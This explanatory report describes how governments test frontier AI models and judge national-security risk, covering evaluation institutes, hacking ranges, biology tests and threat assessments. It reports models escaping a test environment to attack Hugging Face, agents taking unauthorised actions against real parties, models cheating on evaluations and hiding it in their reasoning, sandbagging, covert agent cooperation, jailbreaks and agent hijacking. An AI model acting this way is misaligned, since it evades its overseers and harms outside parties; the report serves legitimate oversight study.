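# How governments identify national security risks from AI and decide when to intervene

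## What makes advanced AI a national security matter, and who in government handles it?

Advanced AI became a national security concern in the early 2020s, when general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models began to show skill in fields that governments guard closely, including hacking and the handling of dangerous viruses. Private companies build nearly all of these systems, so governments depend on outsiders for much of what they know about a new model. Mostly since 2023, governments have had to work out how to test these models and weigh the results, and when to restrict a model that its owner wants to sell.

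### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, whereas older systems did a single job, such as playing chess. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone who has them and enough computer chips can run the model without its developer.

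Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that screen questions and answers. These measures are called safeguards, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past them. Jailbreaks had become harder to find by early 2026, but users could still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps.

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers. They send a request, and the company's computers run the model and return only the answer. The company can therefore watch for misuse, close an account, repair a safeguard for every user at once, or switch the model off. Two of America's most capable models were offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because the US government intervened (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

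Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Researchers can study these "open-weight" models closely, poorer institutions can build on them, and a hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company. But a user can also retrain an open-weight model on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests, without the developer ever knowing. Once the weights are released, no one can recall them. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but private copies survive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem for this reason.

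How late a government can usefully intervene depends on whether a model is hosted or has open weights. Officials can still have some effect after a hosted model is released, but with open weights they need to act before release. Hosting gives them only limited extra time. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a dangerous ability that sits behind a company's servers today will probably be downloadable fairly soon.

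### Five kinds of risk

The risk with the most evidence is that AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The American debate changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had cyber abilities it considered too dangerous for public release. Rosen and Covino describe in *After Mythos* how Anthropic instead gave limited access to defenders, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first. Finding a vulnerability takes the same skill whether the aim is to patch it or exploit it, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

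The main fear about AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is that AI will give expert knowledge to people who lacked it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot advanced laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, outperformed 43% of experts on the test, and by 2025 the company's o3 outperformed 94%. Most virologists in a survey had expected no model to surpass a top virology team until after 2030.

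Even with a model that scores well on laboratory questions, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to produce a weapon, and researchers find it hard to say how far those barriers still hold. Governments need to know the marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Experts have nonetheless become more concerned. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international consensus that better AI performance in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

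A foreign state might also obtain an American or British model by stealing the weights, or by diversion, in which a customer or employee passes on access or technical secrets. Theft would combine the dangers of open release with the abilities of the strongest closed models, and the thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Its nearest example is an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a competent intelligence service would try to keep it secret.

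Foreign models can also bring risks into a country through hidden flaws. A company that builds its products on a downloaded model inherits its flaws, which could include a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that a particular input triggers. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026, and the US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then assessed it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newer name, lists looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems among the centre's duties.

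Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The examples were hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment during one of the company's cybersecurity tests, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models took information that helped them score higher on the test, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate damage was limited.

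Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The report counts an event as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. The Hugging Face attack did not meet that condition, but it makes the earlier judgement less reassuring.

### A technology that the state did not build

The atomic bomb came out of government laboratories such as Los Alamos. Military money paid for much of early computing, and the early internet grew from research at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced projects. The state had chosen this work, knew the people doing it and could keep the results secret. Jake Sullivan, then the White House national security adviser, contrasted this with AI in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in January 2025, three days before he left office. He said AI development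 sits outside government and its security clearances, in companies with the power of nation-states.

Private companies control much of the money, computing power and expertise behind advanced AI. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. The United States holds about 74% of the world's AI computing power, and private owners control almost 94% of that American share. The same few firms employ most of the people who understand how the models work.

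Unlike the companies, governments know which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal models, and they have classified knowledge of weapons. A developer cannot easily judge whether its model's answer about a nuclear device is harmless, because the people who could tell it are not free to discuss the subject. For this reason, Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess its models for nuclear risks. Egan and colleagues call the overall situation "a public problem in private hands", which is a fair description, although governments hold part of the expertise.

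It is harder for governments to get the information they need. Companies usually run their newest models internally before releasing them, and Rosen and Covino observe that testing of these models is voluntary and uneven. Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, but it published only a brief document on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launch, and a fuller safety evaluation later. Booth reports that no law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because the state laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

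A government in this position can ask companies to cooperate, pay them to, or compel them. The United States has mostly asked. In May 2026 NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre evaluate models before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, set up another voluntary scheme, under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Officials finished the details in August, but as of September the White House had not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. The weakness of asking is that a company can decline, as the Congressional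 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes.

Buying AI models gives officials direct experience with them and some leverage as customers. The Pentagon awarded leading AI companies $200 million contracts in July 2025. Governments have compelled AI companies less often, and the June 2026 shutdown is the main American example.

### The bodies involved

No single agency handles all of this, and most of the agencies below existed long before frontier models became a concern. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. In October 2026, the president also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new White House task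 force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

| Body | What it does about frontier AI |
|---|---|
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Runs unclassified tests of models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks; assesses foreign models |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides, using classified cyber tests, which models are covered frontier models; works with industry on securing AI technology |
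| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Directs the cyber defence of civilian federal networks; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse that coordinates the finding and patching of software flaws; helps design the early-access scheme |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, US Commerce Department) | Licenses exports of sensitive technology; can tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence |
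| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the US intelligence agencies; chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force |
| Energy Department laboratories | Supply expertise on nuclear weapons and other scientific matters that companies cannot get elsewhere |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests frontier models and researches AI risks for the British government |
| EU AI Office (European Commission) | Supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |

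CAISI is weaker than its place at the top of the table suggests. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

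### Measuring, judging and deciding

The work of all these bodies involves three tasks, which public argument often confuses. The first is to find out what a model can do, usually through an evaluation, which is a structured test of the model's abilities or of how well its safeguards hold. The second is to judge the danger, which requires knowledge that tests of the model can't provide, such as who wants to do harm and how good the defences are. The third is to decide whether to act, for which officials have to consider their legal powers and how much a restriction would hinder people who use the model for ordinary work.

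Companies have responded differently to alarming test results, each relying on its own assessment of the danger. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public.

Governments face the same choice with less information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their problem an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but harm may occur before firm evidence is available. One partial answer is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company or government has said in advance that it will add safeguards or step in. But a threshold is only as strong as the action attached to it. When a model crosses the NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409,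 its developer may offer the government early access, but the order gives no agency the power to hold the model back.

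## How do governments test what a model can do?

Officials can't decide whether a model has crossed a threshold until someone measures what it can do. Most of the published government measurements come from UK AISI and CAISI. Their staff get access to a model, often before its release, give it tasks that resemble steps in a real attack, and compare its results with those of human experts or earlier models. This is a good way to establish that a model can do something, but a much poorer way to establish that it can't or to predict what an attacker would achieve with it outside a laboratory.

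### From agreement to report

Testing of American models is voluntary, so it starts with an agreement between the developer and the government. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The American and British institutes had agreed that April to test models together. By the end of the year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, according to UK AISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, only a few of which are public.

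Governments can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers.

Testers also have to choose which version of a model to test. When CAISI measures the abilities of American models, it uses versions without the developer's filters, known as classifiers, but with the model's trained refusals still in place. In the results, a request blocked by a filter would look the same as an inability, and an attacker who stole the model's weights would not face the filters.

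UK AISI has gone further and given models open internet access during hacking tests, since a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise in which seven models worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without supervision. In ten runs in July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made it appear that no legitimate solution existed, but in others the agent had everything it needed for one.

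The institute found no resulting harm. It acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved, and it now requires a specific reason for granting that access. In September it published a test of this tendency. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Choosing the tasks takes expertise that no single agency has. In November 2024 the US institute set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the cyber, biological and chemical risks on CAISI's list, as well as skills that would matter for loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, which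 is tested in simplified form.

CAISI's list omits nuclear weapons, presumably because the most useful questions are classified. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration handles that testing. It has assessed Anthropic's models and worked with the company to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on Claude.

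Once the tasks are ready, testers try to get the model's best possible performance, a process called elicitation. A model may fail only because the prompt was poorly written or because it lacked a tool that any attacker would have given it. For example, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Test results also depend on how long a model can work on a task. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers have to cap how many a model may use on each task. UK AISI has found that raising this cap changes how difficult a task the model can solve and how fast the field as a whole appears to be advancing.

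A raw score means little without a comparison. UK AISI estimates how many hours a human expert would need to complete long hacking exercises. CAISI places models on a common scale using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each task is. A 400-point gain on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved a task 50% of the time would then solve it about 91% of the time.

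The testers pass their findings to the developer, who can then fix weaknesses. In Britain this happens both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A public report may follow, but sometimes too late to be useful. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, 2026, three weeks after the model's release. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute were quicker with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, though they had run only a small selection of tests.

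### Hacking exercises

Hacking tests have produced the clearest results so far, partly because success is easy to check. UK AISI's basic test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a vulnerable system. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

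Tasks like these test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's trends report found that models struggled with realistic multi-stage challenges. Four months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

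| Model | Published | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not given | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | July 2026 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 (open weights planned) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

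Kimi K3's single success is the most important result in the table for policymakers. In April, only one model was known to have finished the exercise, and Anthropic was withholding it from the public. By late July, Kimi K3 had finished it too, though much less reliably, and its developer planned to release the weights publicly.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. In May the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

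Both institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that covers a narrower skill. The model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and has to turn each one into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so small differences on such tests deserve little weight.

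### Biology and chemistry

No responsible tester will have a model help make a pathogen, so testers measure biological capabilities indirectly. The simplest way is to give the model an exam. In 2024, UK AISI gave five models and a group of human experts the same set of more than 600 private, expert-written questions on biology and chemistry. The human experts could search the web and take up to an hour. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that three models performed about as well as the experts, one did slightly worse, and the fifth gave many partial or incomplete answers. One of the models beat the experts on some topics.

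That was an early result. Later models' virology scores suggest that a written exam no longer distinguishes them from experts, and such an exam measures only knowledge. By the end of 2025, UK AISI was testing whether models could help with practical laboratory problems. It found that they could combine images with text to give troubleshooting advice, which is closer to what a novice would need.

An uplift study measures the effect on people directly. Researchers give one group access to a model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same harmless substitute for a dangerous task, and the gap between them is the uplift. Nothing else comes as near to measuring marginal risk. But the studies are slow and expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as a determined attacker would. There is also no settled way to run them. The centre released its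 first draft of general guidance, CAISSI's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, 2026, and is taking comments until February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

Biological risks come from specialised models as well as chatbots. Scientists use these models to predict or design proteins and other biological molecules, and CAISSI has a team that evaluates them. Developers can restrict access to them, but that only helps if outsiders can't easily build their own. In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether general coding agents could recreate published biological tools from limited information, to judge how well such restrictions would work.

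A companion study looked at a different protection, in which developers of open-weight protein models leave dangerous data out of training. The institute found that this was effective and left the models' other abilities largely intact. But the protection may not survive if someone trains the model further, so a government that relied on the initial test could overestimate how safe the model stays after release.

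### Testing the safeguards

In a safeguard test, the developer's filters are turned back on and testers try to get past them. A common measure is the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. For UK AISI, that time rose from minutes to several hours by late 2025, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Every system remained vulnerable to some method. Two months later, the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so measuring hours of human effort may overstate how strong the safeguards are.

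Testing is much more effective when the company helps. UK AISI reported in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had given both institutes non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. An outside attacker would lack this access, but it lets testers find weaknesses before someone else does through patience or luck.

In one case, work with NIST uncovered two new vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. The company's engineers at first thought they were useless to an attacker, but researchers then found a way to combine them with agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads take over its behaviour. CyberScoop reported that the combination could have let a sophisticated attacker gain control of the computer systems the agent was using.

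CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much a test result can depend on how a request is worded. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose, and tried them with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way. It then refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, which involve building an attack but have no stated malicious purpose, so the first test alone would have made the safeguards look fairly good.

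GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not correctness, so the results do not show how useful the answers would be. Because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, these figures are only a minimum for what a malicious user could get.

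### Checking foreign models

Since September 2025 CAISI has also assessed Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and two from Moonshot. Officials want to know how far behind China is, and whether American companies can safely build on models that are free to download. In its first assessment, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that security weaknesses and censorship might pose risks to developers, consumers and national security.

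Estimates of how far China lags in AI have varied with the model and the skill tested. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to a GPT model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking, the skill that worries governments most, GLM-5.2 was similar to a Claude model from February, a lag of four months.

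CAISI's duties include ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards, so a sceptical reader might discount its comparisons of American and Chinese products. British results provide some reassurance. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

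The security findings are narrower than the comparisons of ability. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. An automated system that searches for new attacks had more success, though it needed more attempts than with other open-weight models. The assessment had no section on censorship or backdoors, even though looking for backdoors is one of the centre's duties. A backdoor is hard to find with a fixed list of questions, because the list would have to include the input that triggers it. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so its results may not apply to people who use it through Z.ai's service.

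### How much weight a result can bear

Success in a test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts can evidently do it, but one that never completes it might have succeeded with a better prompt or more tokens. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. The model's performance was still rising at that limit, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens.

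But a model can also succeed by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tests, for instance by looking up solutions online or attacking the testing software. The study covered five models with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

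Most attempts to cheat probably do not distort the published scores. When NIST staff searched CAISI's old test records in 2025, they found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on one public hacking benchmark. The figure was at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

Cheating by the model significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. UK AISI reads its test records by hand before publishing and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its results. This checking takes time that testers may not have before a launch. They can't shorten it by asking the model, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning.

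A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has run an exercise to compare ten ways of detecting this. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent it had placed in a sealed environment still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model knows nothing about its surroundings, although such knowledge is not the same as deliberately hiding an ability.

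A model that recognizes it is being tested may also behave more recklessly than it would in ordinary use, because it thinks nothing around it is real. After the July incident, UK AISI could not establish how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as the models improve. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored nearly the same on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (91.4% and 92.9%), but far apart on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private (41.7% and 80.1%). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that no developer could have trained on.

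Private tests are the obvious remedy, but good ones are expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder hacking benchmark from serious, unpublished security flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead.

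The widest gap is between simulated networks such as The Last Ones and defended ones. The Last Ones has no security team watching it, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a path that its designers know will work. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The institute plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, partly because undefended ranges are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

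Some evidence has since come from real networks. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their systems had hacked outside parties during testing. These incidents were not designed as measurements, so they provide no success rate, but they make it hard to argue that the skills exist only in simulations. However, the most serious attempt in UK AISI's own incident failed because a human volunteer recognised malicious code and refused it. The simulated networks lack this kind of defence.

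### Models that testers never see

These tests cover only models that a company submits or releases. CAISI's agreements centre on testing before deployment, which can leave out the period when a developer is using a new model internally. After its July incident, UK AISI warned that harm may come from capable agents working inside a laboratory as well as from members of the public who misuse a released model. A test shortly before launch comes too late to catch harm that occurs during internal use.

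Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training, Axios reports. Taylor, who established the American centre, argues for public, standardised testing tools built where developers work, as they work. Governments have taken a few steps in this direction. UK AISI has tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models internally, and has examined a pre-release snapshot of at least one Claude model. NIST has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. But UK AISI could do this work only because the companies gave it access, and neither institute has an independent way to check which other models a company is running or what they can do.

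## How do test results, incidents and intelligence become a judgement of risk?

Suppose testers report that a model can take over a small, undefended company network in three out of ten attempts. To judge the risk, an analyst also has to find out who would use the model, what else they would need, how strong their targets' defences are, and how soon rivals will have the same ability.

The risk depends heavily on who is likely to use the model and whom they target. A large intelligence service already employs people who can break into such a network, so the model mainly saves it time. A criminal gang without such people gains much more, but it still needs access to the network, money to run the model and a way to collect a ransom. A bank with a security team may stop an attack that a rural water company would not. If open-weight models reach the same level within four to seven months, as UK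 AISI's comparisons suggest, restricting one hosted model gives defenders only about that long to prepare.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, give similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They recommend asking whether a new ability changes an existing balance, such as the one between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. That question is harder to answer in biology. Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, while real cases of biological misuse are rare. An analyst who learns that a model has beaten most virologists on a test therefore has few past attacks against which to judge the result.

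### The American threat assessment

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to report each year on the threats they consider most serious. The March 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) has about a page on AI. It was the first edition with a separate section on technology, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026).

The agencies treat AI mainly as a contest between states. They call China the most capable competitor and believe it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They note that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars and could help design weapons, and they want humans to keep control of it. But their AI section does not discuss any particular model, define a dangerous level of ability or estimate how likely an attack is. Their section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

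Gabbard (2026), then the Director of National Intelligence, made that connection when she presented the assessment to the Senate. She expected AI to accelerate cyber threats, and cited an operation in August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) attributes the operation to China, but Gabbard's written statement names no country. The attribution matters because a government would respond differently to a criminal gang than to a foreign state.

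The assessment also doesn't reliably show which dangers the agencies have ruled out. Defense One found no meaningful mention in it of AI's use in disinformation or election interference, which intelligence leaders had discussed at length in 2024. The administration had since dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation, so the omission may reflect political priorities more than a judgement that the danger has passed.

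The agencies used information available up to March 14 and looked mainly at the following year. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed the hacking capabilities of Mythos Preview. Officials can get newer information in classified briefings, but the public document was out of date on the ability that would dominate the year's debate. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They would rather track several indicators continuously, such as the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own.

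### How the British filters can miss AI

Britain ranks dangers by likelihood and impact in its National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which underlies the public National Risk Register. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI dangers can be left out of this ranking because the NSRA excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

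If a hazard has a 1% chance of occurring over ten years, and the chance is the same every year, its yearly probability *p* satisfies 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.01, which makes *p* about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the NSRA's floor, so the hazard passes the likelihood filter. If the hazard instead depends on a kind of model that nobody will have until year three, it lies outside the two-year window and is left out of the assessment, however much harm it could do.

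Filters are reasonable because estimates about distant events are unreliable and ministers could not use a register that listed every imaginable danger. But they leave the government less time to prepare. Once the hazard enters the window, officials have at most two years to pass laws, train staff and agree on who is in charge. A five-year window would help, but it would still exclude the same hazard if it began in year six.

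The British register also classes AI as a chronic risk (a long-running pressure) rather than an acute one (a sudden event that needs an emergency response). AI can pose both kinds of risk, from a gradual loss of trust in online information to an AI agent that starts attacking hospitals. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the classification leaves Britain with only one current way to prepare for sudden AI crises, the National Capabilities Assessment, which is a separate review of the government's ability to respond.

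Even a correct ranking can lead to the wrong preparations. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic did come. But the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19.

### Planning by what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues would start by planning the response. In capability-based planning, officials imagine many different crises and ask what the government would have to be able to do in each. "Capability" here means the government's, not the model's. For example, officials might ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

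The method has three steps:

1. Planners build a library of scenarios that differ as much as possible, for instance in whether someone intends the harm and whether a human approves the crucial action.
2. They rate each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether it would help, whether the government could use it without special preparation, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be, and what harm it might cause to others.
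3. They choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities across four kinds of crisis: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control, and concentration of power. They judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with most of the necessary capabilities might still fail. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise in cyber and biological crises.

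Coordination within government and between countries ranked at or near the top under most of the priority rules. But when the researchers counted only measures that could decide the outcome of a crisis, coordination within government fell sharply, and containing the deployed model ranked first. These results are tentative because the researchers did the rating themselves and rated each capability at most twice.

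The main objection is that a government cannot use the method to decide which risk to fund first. A finance ministry that can afford either a vaccine stockpile or a system for shutting down runaway AI agents needs to know roughly how likely each danger is. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their ratings rank risks only roughly and cannot be used to allocate a budget.

The choice of scenarios also brings likelihood back into the assessment. If every scenario counts equally, a set with many cyberattacks will favour cyber defence. Something similar happened in the United States, where 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism.

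The method also doesn't specify when officials should start spending. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Governments can sensibly combine the approaches, using likelihood to divide large budgets and capability planning to find gaps that are cheap to close. For instance, naming a lead agency for each type of AI crisis costs little and doesn't require agreement on how likely each crisis is.

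### What governments learned from two incidents, and when

Incidents happen outside the laboratory, so they provide evidence that tests and forecasts cannot. In 2026, though, governments depended on the companies involved to find out what had happened.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. By August 3, members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Later that month, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before the attack. Anyone who judged the danger only from the first disclosure would have missed this cooperation, which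 matters because agents that cooperate covertly are harder to contain than one agent acting alone.

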